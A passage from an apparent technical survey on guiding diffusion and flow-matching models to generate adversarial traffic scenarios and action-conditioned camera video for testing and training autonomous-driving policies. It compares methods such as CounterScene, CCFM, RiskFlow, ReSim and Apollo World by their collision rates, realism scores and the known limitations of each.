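where $\mu_\theta$ is the mean that the unguided sampler would use, $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the fresh noise, and $\hat x_0$ is the network's current prediction of the finished scene.

To steer car B towards the ego vehicle, the sampler first uses the network to predict finished paths from the noisy ones. It computes the guidance loss on those predictions and backpropagates through the network to find which changes to the noisy values would lower the loss most. It then shifts the mean of its next step in that direction, adds the usual noise and moves to the next lower noise level. If a mask limits the shift to B's values, the other cars respond to B only through the network.

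This step approximates the gradient using a single predicted scene, whereas the exact gradient would reflect every finished scene that the noisy one could still become. Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, call the exact gradient intractable and note that single-scene approximations are usually reliable only when little noise remains. For example, if a car may either stop before a crossing or clear it, the network at high noise predicts the average, a car halfway across, and the cost registers a collision that occurs in neither future. Pal and colleagues therefore guide their generated cars only late in the process, and they place more of the 20 denoising steps there.

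### Costs in common use

Most systems add up several costs, each with its own weight.

| Aim | Cost at each future time step $k$ |
|---|---|
| Get close to the ego vehicle | $\lVert p_{\text{adv}}(k) - p_{\text{ego}}(k)\rVert$ |
| Shorten the time to collision | $-\exp\left(-\frac{t_c(k)^2}{2\lambda_t} - \frac{d_c(k)^2}{2\lambda_d}\right)$ |
| Cut into the ego vehicle's lane | $\delta(k)^2$ |
| Brake in front | $\max(s(k) - s^*(k),\ 0)^2$ |
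| Stay on the road | $\max(0,\ m - d_{\text{road}}(k))^2$ |
| Keep clear of other cars | $\text{softplus}\left((d_{\text{safe}} - d(k))/\kappa\right)$ |

The sampler steers the adversary car, whose position is $p_{\text{adv}}$. If both cars kept their current velocities, they would be closest after time $t_c$, at distance $d_c$. The offset from the centre of the ego vehicle's lane is $\delta$, the distance driven is $s$, and $s^*$ is the distance allowed by the planned braking. A car's distance inside the road edge is $d_{\text{road}}$, and its road-edge cost is zero when this distance exceeds the margin $m$. Softplus, a smooth version of $\max(0,\cdot)$, penalises a gap $d$ smaller than $d_{\text{safe}}$. The constants $\lambda_t$, $\lambda_d$ and $\kappa$ set how sharply the costs change.

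The time-to-collision cost reflects danger earlier than distance does. For example, a car that is 20 m away, closes at 10 m/s and would pass 1 m to the side has $t_c = 2$ s and $d_c = 1$ m. Aiming the adversary at the ego vehicle's current position tends to produce abrupt crashes, so Pal and colleagues compare the adversary at step $k$ with the ego vehicle at a later step. With a lead of one second, for example, the adversary reaches the ego vehicle's path a second before the ego vehicle does, which gives the ego vehicle some time to respond.

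The balance between competing aims depends on how each guidance cost is weighted and when it is active. *RiskFlow* gives closeness a weight of 50 and staying on the road a weight of 1. E2E-CDiff turns on its collision-seeking cost only within a set distance of the ego vehicle, so the adversary drives normally until then. Costs that keep traffic orderly also reduced off-road driving in tests by Li, Ge and colleagues. Steered cars were off the road 7.31% of the time with no guidance, 3.50% with the road cost alone, and 1.26% with road, speed and collision-avoidance costs together.

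### The closest gap as a worked example

Let the closest gap between the ego vehicle and any other car follow a normal distribution with a mean of 20 m and a standard deviation of 5 m, and let $J$ be the gap itself. The guided density for a gap $g$ is then

$$p_\lambda(g) \propto e^{-(g-20)^2/50}\; e^{-0.6\,g} \propto e^{-(g-5)^2/50}$$

with $\lambda = 0.6$ per metre. A linear cost moves the mean of a normal distribution by $\lambda\sigma^2$, here $0.6 \times 25 = 15$ m, and leaves the spread alone. The guided gaps therefore have a mean of 5 m and the same standard deviation of 5 m.

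A 5 m gap was three standard deviations below the original mean, and about 0.13% of scenes had a smaller gap. After guidance, 50% do. If a gap below zero counts as a crash, crashes go from about one scene in 32,000 to one in six. The single-prediction shortcut is exact in this example because the distribution is normal and the cost is linear, but neither is true of real traffic.

Half the generated scenes now show a gap that one real scene in 740 has. Importance weights correct for this. The weight of a sample is its original density divided by its guided density:

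$$w(g) = \frac{p(g)}{p_\lambda(g)} = e^{0.6\,g - 7.5}$$

A sample with a 5 m gap has weight $e^{-4.5}$, about 0.011, so it should count as roughly one ninetieth of a scene. Among 1,000 guided samples, about 500 have gaps under 5 m, and their weights add up to about 1.35. Dividing by 1,000 gives the true share of scenes with gaps under 5 m, 0.13%.

Reweighting the guided samples works badly for ordinary driving. Only one or two of the 1,000 guided samples have a gap above 20 m, and these, with weights of 90 or more, must represent the half of real traffic with gaps that large. Estimates of normal behaviour need unguided samples or the original logs.

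A learner that ignores the weights overestimates the risk of a crash. Suppose the penalty is 100 points for a crash and 1 point for braking hard for a nearby car. At the real crash rate in the example, the expected penalty for not braking is 0.003 points, so braking hard isn't worth it. At the guided rate, the expected penalty is about 16 points, so the policy will learn to brake hard for every nearby car.

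Before importance sampling was applied to diffusion models, Zhao and colleagues, in work cited by *RiskFlow*, used it to speed up safety tests of lane-change cut-ins while preserving the statistics of the original events. The weights are harder to trust with a diffusion model, because the shortcut keeps the sampler from drawing exactly from $p_\lambda$ and the weights cannot correct a mistake in $p$ itself. If the true standard deviation in the example were 6 m, gaps under 5 m would occur in 0.62% of scenes, nearly five times as often as the model implies, and the reweighted samples would still give 0.13%. The collision rates that follow are not reweighted, so they describe what a generator does at a given setting, not how often such crashes happen on roads.

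### What the methods change

Two systems from 2023, DiffScene (Xu, Petiushko and colleagues) and the closed-loop simulator *SAFE-SIM* (Chang, 2023), established the approach of steering a learned traffic model with collision costs. SAFE-SIM chooses its adversary by distance to the ego vehicle and directs it with proposed trajectories.

Later methods differ mainly in which car they steer and when during sampling they steer it. *CCDiff* (2025) chooses which car to steer by ranking the road users with a causal analysis of the scene. Its denoising network also takes a graph of their interactions as an extra input.

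Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CounterScene*, look for the one car whose present behaviour keeps the scene safe. For cars on crossing paths, they compute a danger score:

$$s = \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{\Delta t + 0.5}$$

Here $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the relative speed and $\Delta t$ is the difference between the two arrival times at the crossing point. A car with a relative speed of 12 m/s that would arrive 3.5 seconds before or after the ego vehicle scores 3. A car with a relative speed of 6 m/s that would arrive 0.7 seconds before or after it scores 5, so the method steers the second car.

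CounterScene then removes whatever kept that car out of the way. One guidance term draws it to the crossing point, and another shrinks the difference in arrival times from halfway through denoising onwards. If the car originally waited and arrived two seconds late, the target difference is one second at the halfway point, half a second at three quarters, and zero at the end. Guidance is weak early and stronger later, which also limits the damage from the single-prediction shortcut. The other cars follow the traffic model and can react.

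RiskFlow (June 2026) applies guidance after generation instead of during denoising. Its network learns the average velocity that carries noise to a finished sequence of accelerations and turns, so one run replaces 100 denoising steps. The system then improves the sequence with 30 gradient steps on the cost functions. Each step runs only the vehicle model, which takes much less compute than the network.

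*CCFM* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the push with a hard constraint. Its generator uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which a network learns the velocity that carries noise to data and follows it over several steps. A scoring rule picks an adversary and one of four crash types: rear-end, side, cut-in or head-on. After each sampling step, the algorithm replaces the adversary's plan with the nearest plan that would cause this crash with a set time, contact point, angle and severity. The ego vehicle replans twice a second, so it can still avoid the crash.

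In September 2026, Pal and colleagues used one diffusion model, trained on nuPlan, to drive both the ego vehicle and its adversary. The model samples the ego vehicle's motion with no collision cost, and separately samples the adversary's with the cut-in, braking or time-to-collision costs. The costs can also be applied in sequence, so that a car too far ahead to affect the ego vehicle first brakes until the gap has closed and then cuts in.

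### Collision rates, realism and time

Li, Liang and colleagues tested four methods against the same lane-following ego planner in eight-second nuScenes simulations. STRIVE is an older method that optimises trajectories within a learned traffic model. Realism deviation is the averaged Wasserstein distance used for CTG, so lower is better.

| Method | Ego vehicle and adversary collided | Realism deviation | Simulation time |
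|---|---|---|---|
| CCDiff | 4.0% | 0.49 | 181 s |
| STRIVE | 20.8% | 0.83 | 466 s |
| SAFE-SIM | 25.8% | 0.63 | 129 s |
| CCFM | 46.4% | 0.78 | 123 s |

CCFM produced the most crashes but was somewhat less realistic than the two other diffusion methods. In a separate test, Li, Liang and colleagues added a SAFE-SIM-style collision cost to their unguided model. The collision rate rose only from 8.2% to 10.2%, while the realism deviation worsened from 0.77 to 0.92. They conclude that soft guidance is weak. But SAFE-SIM itself reached a 25.8% collision rate with that kind of cost, so their weak result may be partly due to a cost that suited their model poorly.

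Collision rates from different studies are not comparable. CCDiff produced collisions in 4.0% of scenes in the table above, but its collision rate in the CounterScene experiments was 12.3% on nuScenes at horizons of eight to ten seconds and 40.2% on nuPlan at seven seconds.

CounterScene had a collision rate of 22.7% in the same nuScenes test, and its paths stayed closer to the recorded ones than CCDiff's (1.88 m off on average, compared with 2.09 m). Jing and colleagues call CCDiff the strongest baseline, but STRIVE had a higher collision rate than CCDiff, at 15.3%, with paths 2.72 m off. The test kept only the most dangerous of each method's 16 attempts per scene, so the rates for a single attempt would be lower.

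CounterScene did less well on nuPlan, a dataset that neither it nor CCDiff had trained on. At three seconds its collision rate was only 5.4%, compared with 14.1% for CCDiff, although the ego vehicle braked hard about equally often with both. At seven seconds the collision rates were equal. CounterScene's path error remained lower throughout.

Jing and colleagues also kept the model and the costs fixed and changed only the rule for choosing the adversary. The collision rate was 11.0% with CounterScene's rule, 10.0% with a random choice, 9.5% with SAFE-SIM's rule and 8.0% with CCDiff's. On 100 scenes these differences amount to a few crashes. The rule had a larger effect on the paths, which were 0.72 m off the recording with CounterScene's rule and 1.00 to 1.04 m off with the others, because a badly chosen car needs more distortion to become dangerous.

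RiskFlow's main gain is speed. On one GPU, a closed-loop scene took 48.6 seconds on average, compared with 1.7 minutes for CTG, 3.75 minutes for CCDiff and 18 minutes for CTG++. With five steered cars, RiskFlow and CCDiff both scored 0.55 on controllability, a rescaled collision rate, and RiskFlow scored higher on realism (0.74 compared with 0.54). Both scores run from 0 to 1.

The controllability score is a poor measure of steering because it counts crashes between any two vehicles, including the many that a traffic model causes by accident. In RiskFlow's ablation with five steered cars, the unguided one-step model had a collision in 49% of scenes, and the complete system, which adds a cost meant to encourage collisions, had one in 46%. When an ordinary diffusion model replaced the one-step model, adding the collision cost lowered the rate from 48% to 33%.

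Li, Ge and colleagues report that E2E-CDiff's collision-seeking cost raised collisions per kilometre from 5.68 to 20.77 when a rule-based planner drove the ego vehicle. Even the lower rate is far above anything on a real road. E2E-CDiff keeps all 100 denoising steps and needs 857 milliseconds per decision, which is too slow for driving a car in real time but matters less in a simulator that doesn't have to run in real time.

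Pal and colleagues hand-picked 25 mostly ordinary nuPlan scenes, added an adversary that cut in and braked, and tested two diffusion planners. The rate of collisions that were the ego vehicle's fault rose from 4% for both planners to 23% for one and 26% for the other. Each scene accounts for four percentage points, so the two planners did about equally badly on collisions. The planner that was better in ordinary traffic lost more on nuPlan's overall driving score, falling from 84.7 to 54.0, while the other fell from 80.5 to 67.3. The adversary's realism deviation was 0.36 to 0.38. In the cut-in and braking scenes that Pal and colleagues examined closely, both planners relied on braking and neither tried to steer round the adversary.

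### Crashes that nobody could avoid

A generator that scores well on collisions may just be driving cars into the ego vehicle. In the CCFM tests, 50.5% of the impacts were on the ego vehicle's rear, compared with 10.2% for SAFE-SIM, and a driver can rarely avoid being hit from behind. Li, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation does not separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones. At least some were avoidable, because the collision rate was 51.6% when the ego vehicle used the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following the car ahead, and 36.1% when it used PDM, a planner that explicitly checks for collisions.

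Good realism scores do not rule out dangerous behavior, since a car that runs a red light at a steady 50 km/h does well on acceleration and jerk. Staying close to the recorded path does not rule it out either, since a one-second change in timing can turn a safe crossing into a crash.

Unavoidable crashes are also poor training data. If every action leads to the same crash, every action has the same value, and the policy can't learn which one to choose. It can still learn to avoid the situations that lead to such crashes, provided the adversary behaves as a real driver might, but if the adversary can hit the vehicle from anywhere, the policy learns to avoid traffic.

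One reply is to limit how aggressive the adversary may become. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, compute the states from which the ego vehicle could still stay safe if it drove as well as possible. They define

$$V(s) = \min_{\pi}\, \max_{t}\, h(s_t)$$

where $h$ is −1 while every other car is further away than a set threshold, and positive otherwise. The maximum picks out the worst moment of the future, and the minimum picks the best policy $\pi$ for the ego vehicle. If $V(s) \le 0$, some policy keeps the distance throughout. If $V(s) > 0$, none does. Chen and colleagues learn $V$ offline from a fixed set of safe and unsafe drives, with a mirrored form of the lopsided averaging in implicit Q-learning.

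The adversary in FREA is a policy trained with PPO, not a diffusion model. It is rewarded for being adversarial only while the ego vehicle is in the safe set and stays there. Otherwise, it is trained to restore the ego vehicle's safety. At intersections in two CARLA towns, adding this limit to the same kind of adversary cut the ego vehicle's collision rate from 37.5% to 5.0% in one town and from 30.0% to 5.7% in the other. Near misses remained more frequent than in ordinary simulated traffic.

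The ego vehicle's rate of infeasible states fell much less in the first town, from 35.6% to 31.1%. The threshold explains part of this, since a state counts as infeasible when no policy can keep the set distance, even if a crash is still avoidable. Chen and colleagues add that the estimated region changes with the training settings, because they had limited data, and that their adversary tends to break traffic rules. A diffusion sampler could use $V$ as an additional cost term, but it would inherit these errors.

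The other approach leaves the adversary unconstrained and sorts the crashes afterwards. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) replay each crash with the adversary's path unchanged and a careful-driver model in place of the tested system. If the careful driver avoids the crash, they hold the tested system responsible. Their main careful-driver model is a braking model based on the United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping, and two other models serve as cross-checks.

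| Method | Crashes a careful driver would have avoided | Time steps with infeasible motion |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| SAFE-SIM | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

Motion counts as infeasible if the adversary accelerates or brakes harder than 7 m/s², or exceeds set limits on jerk or sideways acceleration. If these shares carried over to the CCFM comparison, counting only crashes that a careful driver would have avoided would cut STRIVE's collision rate from 20.8% to about 1.5% and SAFE-SIM's from 25.8% to about 12%.

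Xiao, Yan and colleagues built CARS by training a diffusion model on recorded driving, then fine-tuning it with reinforcement learning in closed loop. The fine-tuned model generates aggressive behaviour without a cost function to guide sampling. The reward encourages the adversary to approach the ego vehicle from a plausible direction and collide with it, but has no term for responsibility. The high share of avoidable crashes seems to come from sustained approaches, which give the ego vehicle time to react, and from re-selecting the adversary as the scene develops. Variety in the model also matters, since replacing the eight-component mixture in its output with a single Gaussian cut the avoidable share to 45.2% and raised infeasible motion to 27.4%.

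The careful-driver test can both undercount and overcount avoidable crashes. The reference can only brake along the original path, so the test misses crashes that a driver could have steered around. The adversary keeps to its fixed path and cannot follow a car that has slowed down, which makes some crashes look easier to avoid than they were. The result also depends on the choice of reference model, and crashes were avoidable under all three models in 73.8% of cases. On German roundabouts, only 57.5% were avoidable under the main reference, because braking alone resolves fewer of those conflicts.

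### New dangers or recombined ones

The formula for guidance multiplies $p(x)$ by $e^{-\lambda J(x)}$, so a scene with zero density before guidance has zero density after it, however low $J(x)$ is. Exact guidance can therefore only change the frequency of scenes the model can already generate.

A trained network gives some density to scenes that its data never contained, and a guided sampler can reach them quickly. In the gap example, about 135 of 100,000 recorded scenes would have a gap under 5 m, and three would have a gap below zero. Doubling $\lambda$ to 1.2 moves the mean gap to −10 m, a value that about one recorded scene in a billion would reach. With guidance that strong, the network is extrapolating beyond its data. The sampler might produce a new danger or a car that moves impossibly, and the two cannot be distinguished by their density.

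Most of the useful novelty comes from unfamiliar combinations of familiar movements, which can be a real test for a policy. In the merging scene that Jing and colleagues illustrate, a car on a side road originally waited for the ego vehicle, and in the generated version it pulls out. Drivers in the logs often pull out like that, but not in front of this car at this moment. Jing and colleagues describe their hazards as lying within the learned distribution. Pal and colleagues' sequence of braking and cutting in is a similar combination, and it exposed weaknesses in both planners.

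The recorded scene also limits which dangerous events guidance can produce. When Li, Liang and colleagues made their generator attempt the same crash type in every scene, the resulting crashes matched that type 70.7% of the time for rear-end collisions, 16.4% for head-on collisions and 4.6% for cut-ins. When the system chose the type to suit the scene, the match rate was 84.3%. The system has only four predefined crash types, so any other type can appear only by accident.

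Generative models generally have trouble with hazards that the logs barely cover. Song, Ye and colleagues (2025) reviewed 91 studies in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* and list limited generalisation to underrepresented data among the common limitations. A direct test would remove one type of hazard from the training logs, such as cars reversing out of driveways, and check whether guidance can still produce realistic examples of it. The CounterScene, RiskFlow, CCFM and CARS studies did not run this test. CounterScene and CARS did transfer to new datasets without retraining, which shows that the steering works on unfamiliar roads, but the hazards were still the cut-ins, crossings and rear-end conflicts that the methods were designed to produce.

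## Generating camera views that respond to the car's actions

A policy that drives from camera images, such as the one Noguchi and Yamamoto trained, can't use lists of positions and speeds. It needs images that change correctly when the car brakes or turns. Some video diffusion models generate these images from a road layout and traffic that the user has already chosen. Others, called world models, take the car's planned action and predict what its cameras would see next.

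### Controlling the scene or controlling the car

Training and sampling work as they do for traffic, but each sample is much larger. Four seconds of video from one camera contain about 55 million numbers at ten frames a second and 512 × 896 pixels, while the earlier scene with 20 vehicles contained 3,600. The diffusion model therefore generates a compressed version of the video, as in Scenario Dreamer, and a decoder turns it back into frames.

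*MagicDrive-V2* (2024) generates video to match a chosen layout, given as a road map and a box for each road user. The video covers six cameras around the car, at four times the resolution of the original MagicDrive.

A common way to give the network a layout is to draw it as each camera would see it. In an 896-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 70-degree view, a car 1.8 m wide covers about 58 pixels at 20 m and about 115 at 10 m. If the ego vehicle fails to brake, the box drawn for the car ahead grows from frame to frame, and the network fills it with a car of the right size. The images respond to the ego vehicle because another program recalculates the layout. That program can be one of the traffic generators from the previous sections, so a near collision produced with guidance can become camera footage.

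A world model receives the last few frames and the ego vehicle's planned path. It must predict everything else, including whether the car ahead brakes and whether the two cars collide. It needs no map or bounding boxes, so it can learn from ordinary dashcam video, but it has to learn the consequences of each action from examples.

### Optimistic bias

Careful drivers chose almost every action in driving logs, usually because it was safe at that moment. Suppose the logs contain 1,000 moments in which the ego vehicle waits behind a stopped car, and in 500 of them the car ahead pulls away within a few seconds. The drivers see the traffic light change or the brake lights go out and accelerate in 450 of those 500 cases, and in none of the other 500. The road ahead therefore clears in every clip where the ego vehicle accelerates.

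A model that misses those cues learns to associate acceleration with a clear road, so it generates a clear road whenever it receives that action, even though a car that accelerated at a random one of these moments would hit the car ahead about half the time. A model that picks up the cues still has no examples of a driver accelerating towards a car that remains stopped.

Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) report in *ReSim* that world models trained only on expert driving generate futures that are consistently safe but inaccurate. This optimistic bias makes the model show a safe outcome after a dangerous action. For example, a car ahead can move out of the way, or the ego vehicle can ignore the steering command. In one of their comparisons, Vista, an earlier diffusion world model, failed to follow a path that led off the road. A policy that learns from such clips will overrate the dangerous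 action, because the clips show no crash for the reward to penalize.

The usual quality scores, FID for images and FVD for video, do not measure whether generated views respond correctly to the car's actions. Both compare the statistics of features that a pretrained network extracts from real and generated samples, and lower scores are better. A sharp, smooth clip of a clear road can score well even if it should have shown a collision.

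### ReSim: adding bad driving from a simulator

To show the model what bad actions lead to, Yang and colleagues included deliberately bad driving in the 88,000 clips they collected in the CARLA simulator. About half of the clips come from an expert driving program. In the other half, the expert drives for one second, and then another program makes mistakes for four seconds. It may steer off to one side and keep going, force a sudden lane change, or disable the brakes and accelerate fully into the vehicle ahead.

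They combined these clips with two sources of real driving. OpenDV supplied 4 million clips from front-camera videos filmed around the world, which are varied but don't include the car's actions. NAVSIM, a planning dataset, added 85,000 clips with the car's exact path. Deliberately bad driving therefore makes up only about 1% of the clips. The model learns what streets look like from the real videos, and it learns from the simulated ones what happens when a car leaves the lane or hits something.

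Each clip lasts 4.9 seconds. The network receives the first nine frames and learns to restore the other 40 from noise:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|x - D_\theta(x_t;\, t, h, c, a)\|^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is the compressed future video, $x_t$ its noisy version, $h$ the past frames, $c$ a short text command such as "turning left", and $a$ the future path, given as eight points half a second apart. The network $D_\theta$ predicts the clean video instead of the noise.

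This loss treats each frame separately, so a clip can score well even if the movement between frames is wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore added a second loss, which compares the change from one frame to a later one:

$$L_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_i \tfrac{1}{s}\,\|(d^{\,i+j}-d^{\,i})-(x^{i+j}-x^i)\|^2\right]$$

Here $d$ is the network's output, $i$ counts frames of the compressed video, and $s$ scales the error by the typical amount of motion. Two thirds of the training examples, instead of half, came from the noisier half of the noise levels. At low noise, the network can restore a frame by averaging the neighbouring frames, so it learns little about how things move.

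During training on NAVSIM, the path was hidden from the model half the time so that it also learned to predict without one. The path was never hidden for the CARLA clips, because their swerves can't be predicted from past frames and would have interfered with what the model learned about normal driving. The model started from CogVideoX, an existing text-to-video generator with 2 billion parameters, and training took about 14 days on 40 GPUs.

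Yang and colleagues tested whether the car in the generated video follows the given path. They generated video for 540 clips from Waymo data, which the model had not trained on. A separate network estimated the car's path from each generated video, and they measured how far that estimate was from the recorded path.

| Video | Error without a given path | Error with the recorded path |
|---|---|---|
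| Vista | 5.68 | 1.89 |
| ReSim without simulator clips | 1.47 | 1.18 |
| ReSim | 1.13 | 0.86 |
| Real video | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Even real video has a nonzero score, because the path estimator also makes errors. The simulator clips improved the results even for ordinary driving. ReSim had an FVD of 50.4 on nuScenes, compared with 89.4 for Vista, although Vista, unlike ReSim, had trained on that dataset.

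All of these measurements concern good driving. For bad actions there is no real video to compare with, so 15 people gave 600 answers judging clips from Vista, ReSim, and ReSim without simulator data. ReSim received the most votes for both realism and following the path. Its off-road and collision clips therefore look right to people, but people cannot tell whether this particular car would have stopped in time.

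### Reading a reward from a video

A program can calculate distances and collisions from the positions a traffic generator outputs, but a video contains only pixels, so reinforcement learning needs another way to get a reward. Yang and colleagues trained a network, Video2Reward, to predict a clip's infraction score from its frames. They used 35,000 of their CARLA clips, which the simulator had already scored. The score falls when the car collides, runs a red light, leaves the road or drives unreasonably slowly. Video2Reward uses DINOv2, a pretrained image network whose features work on both simulated and real pictures, so it can score realistic clips after training only on simulated ones.

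To compare several possible paths, the system generates a clip for each, scores every clip and picks the path with the highest score. Yang and colleagues tested this on 300 difficult NAVSIM scenes in which one of two planners failed and the other succeeded. These are the average driving scores, out of 100:

| How the path was chosen | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Planner A alone | 47.7 |
| Planner B alone | 47.2 |
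| Average of the two planners | 66.8 |
| Reward from Vista | 59.2 |
| ReSim without simulator clips, plus Video2Reward | 69.7 |
| ReSim plus Video2Reward | 74.1 |
| Always the better planner | 94.2 |

The two planners' scores add up to 94.9, and always choosing the better one gives 94.2, so the worse planner in each scene must average less than one point. ReSim's score of 74.1 therefore means its reward picked the right planner about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. That is useful, but the reward was still wrong about one time in five in scenes where the two paths differed greatly. The simulator clips account for 4.4 of the 7.3 points that ReSim gained over simple averaging.

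Video2Reward can score only what the clip shows, so if the generator leaves out a crash, the reward will be too high, however good the reward network is.

ReSim takes two minutes on an Nvidia A100 GPU to generate four seconds of video. Rowe and colleagues trained their agents for 100 million steps. At ten steps a second, that would require 2.5 million such clips, which would take one GPU about nine and a half years to generate. ReSim also generates only the front view, while many planners need several cameras. As an illustration, Yang and colleagues ran a front-camera planner inside the generated world from two starting scenes, but they left policy training to future work.

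### Waymo's World Model

In February 2026, Waymo presented its World Model, which adapts Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, to produce both camera images and lidar data (distances measured with laser light). Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo says this lets the World Model simulate situations its cars have never recorded, such as a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac or an elephant on the road.

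Engineers can control the simulation by specifying the car's driving actions, by changing the road layout and the other road users, or by describing the time of day, the weather or a whole scene in words. They use the action control to explore "what if" questions, such as whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded there.

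Waymo compares its learned model with 3D Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a recorded scene as many small 3D blobs so that a program can render it from new viewpoints. The reconstruction breaks down when the simulated route moves too far from the recorded one, because the cameras didn't capture parts of the scene. Waymo says its model stays realistic on new routes.

Waymo's evidence is a set of selected clips. In its announcement, Waymo does not describe the architecture or say whether the model uses diffusion. It reports no error rates, no test of whether the generated future is correct for an altered action, and no results from a policy trained on the output. Varied internet video probably contains some crashes, which might reduce optimistic bias, but the model's ability to generate an elephant is little evidence that it can predict whether a late-braking car will hit one.

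### Apollo World

The Chinese technology company Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service, published far more detail in November 2026. *Apollo World* (Baidu World Model Team, 2026) describes a system that divides the work between a traffic model and an image generator. At each update, the traffic model selects each road user's next movement from 2,048 short motion segments for that user's category, taking into account the ego vehicle's latest action. The traffic model does not use diffusion, but the image generator is a diffusion transformer trained by flow matching. It turns the updated layout into video for ten cameras and data for four lidars.

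A simulator has to produce each image before the ego vehicle can choose its next action, but a normal video model generates all the frames together. The Baidu team therefore trained the generator in stages. The initial model uses the whole clip and 35 denoising steps. The next stage restricts each frame to information from earlier frames. In the last stage, the model learns to generate video in four denoising steps and to continue from its own output instead of real video, which reduces drift. The final model is faster and lost little quality compared with the initial one, as its FVD (lower is better) rose from 38.8 to 45.0 for the six ordinary cameras and fell from 48.7 to 43.4 for the four fisheye cameras.

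The generator can also start from a Gaussian splatting reconstruction and repair it. On test scenes with visible faults, inserted objects or both, the repair lowered the FID from 78.3 to 24.7. This somewhat supports Waymo's point about the weaknesses of reconstruction, though Baidu chose these scenes because they needed repair.

The results on traffic behaviour matter more for training. Baidu ran its own driving software in simulation, once with other road users replaying their recorded movements and once with the reactive traffic model. On ordinary data, the reactive model raised the share of scenes without a collision from 92.3% to 98.9%. On a set of recorded conflicts, every scene ended in a collision with replayed traffic, while 93.7% were collision-free with reactive traffic.

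Baidu interprets this as realistic conflict resolution, and much of it probably is, since real drivers do brake for a car that departs from the recording. But the team also fine-tuned the traffic model with a large penalty for collisions, so its road users may avoid hitting a badly driven ego vehicle more often than real people would. That would be an optimistic bias in the traffic rather than the images. In one illustrated run, a rider on a two-wheeler backs up as the robotaxi approaches. A setting for more aggressive traffic raises the ego vehicle's collision rate from 3.8% to 15.6% on a set of dense interactions, but Baidu does not report which setting matches real drivers' reactions. The team says it still needs a way to separate the policy's mistakes from unrealistic behaviour by the simulated traffic.

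*Apollo World* includes no driving policy trained in the simulator and no comparison with a known alternative future. Baidu used the system to run its existing software through dangerous scenes and full trips, and describes policy learning as a use still to explore.

### Spins, rollovers and the cost of a clip

Ordinary logs contain few or no cars that spin on the spot or roll over, so a video model has hardly any examples to learn from. *ReinDriveGen* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set such movements by hand. It merges the lidar data from all 200 frames of a Waymo scene into a coloured 3D point cloud, and another network fills in the sides of each vehicle that the lidar missed. Once the user has moved or turned any of the vehicles, the system projects the edited points into rough images with black gaps, and a video diffusion model turns these into realistic footage.

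The generator was trained on pairs of rough and real video from the original recordings, so it rendered unusual vehicle positions badly. No real video of the edited scene exists to correct it, so Zhang, Fan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve the generator (not a driving policy). For each of 20 edited situations, such as a spin or a rollover, the generator produces 16 versions of the clip. A preference network compares the same vehicle in each pair of versions, and a version earns reward for every comparison it clearly wins. Training then shifts the generator towards the versions that earned more reward.

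When the ego vehicle's path shifted gradually by 4 m to the left, the system had an FID of 52.0, compared with 66.9 for the next best method. The evidence for spins and rollovers is weaker. The quality score rose steadily during training, but it came from the same preference network that had supplied the reward, so the generator may partly have learned to get higher scores from that network without producing better images. The network also scores only how vehicles look. If a user makes a car roll over at an impossible speed, the system will still render it.

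Each clip has 49 frames, or just under five seconds of driving at ten frames a second, and takes about a minute to generate. Generating 10,000 clips one after another would take about a week. Preparing the system took roughly 500 GPU hours of ordinary training and another 400 of reinforcement learning. This much computation is manageable for a dataset that researchers generate once.

| System | What the user controls | Does diffusion generate the images? |
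|---|---|---|
| *MagicDrive-V2* | Map and boxes | Yes |
| ReSim | Path of the ego vehicle | Yes |
| ReinDriveGen | Edited 3D points | Yes |
| *Apollo World* | Ego vehicle's actions, traffic goals, text | Yes, but another method moves the traffic |
| Waymo World Model | Actions, layout, text | Not stated |

### Running the same moment twice

Generated clips are useful for training only if they show the right future when the car acts differently from the recording. Real logs can't test this because each moment happened only once, but a simulator can rerun the same moment with different actions.

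Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, using 186 short cases in CARLA. In a typical case, a car comes out of a side street while the ego vehicle approaches. They ran every case three times, once with the original ego path, once with a changed path on which the ego vehicle speeds up, slows down or stops, and once with the changed path but without the event, so that the car stays in the side street. The second run is the correct answer. A world model received 1.5 seconds of history and the changed path, and generated the next second.

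They scored each generated clip $\hat Y$ by whether it looked more like the correct video $P$ or the video without the event, $U$:

$$\text{Rec}(\hat Y) = \frac{\Delta(\hat Y) - \Delta(U)}{\Delta(P)-\Delta(U)}, \qquad \Delta(\hat Y) = s(\hat Y, P) - s(\hat Y, U)$$

The similarity $s$ comes from the features of a pretrained image network. A score of 1 means the clip matches the correct video, $P$, and 0 means it matches $U$, the video without the event. Suppose the similarity is 0.90 between $P$ and $U$, 0.88 between the clip and $P$, and 0.92 between the clip and $U$. Then $\Delta$ is 0.10 for $P$, −0.10 for $U$ and −0.04 for the clip, which gives a score of 0.30.

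Vista scored 0.38 on average and DrivingWorld, which does not use diffusion, scored 0.31, so the problem isn't specific to diffusion models. In the side-street cases they scored 0.29 and 0.25. The videos looked fluent, but the car that should have come out of the side street was usually missing.

In the side-street cases, the model could hardly have done better, because the car appears only after the history ends. If $w$ stands for the state of the world, including anything hidden round the corner, the model averages over all the states that fit the history:

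$$p_{\text{model}}(Y) = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim p(w\mid H)}\left[\,p(Y\mid w,a')\,\right]$$

Here $Y$ is the future video, $H$ is the history and $a'$ is the new action. Answering the question about this particular drive requires $p(w\mid H,F^+)$ instead of $p(w\mid H)$, where $F^+$ is the rest of the recording, which shows that the car was there.

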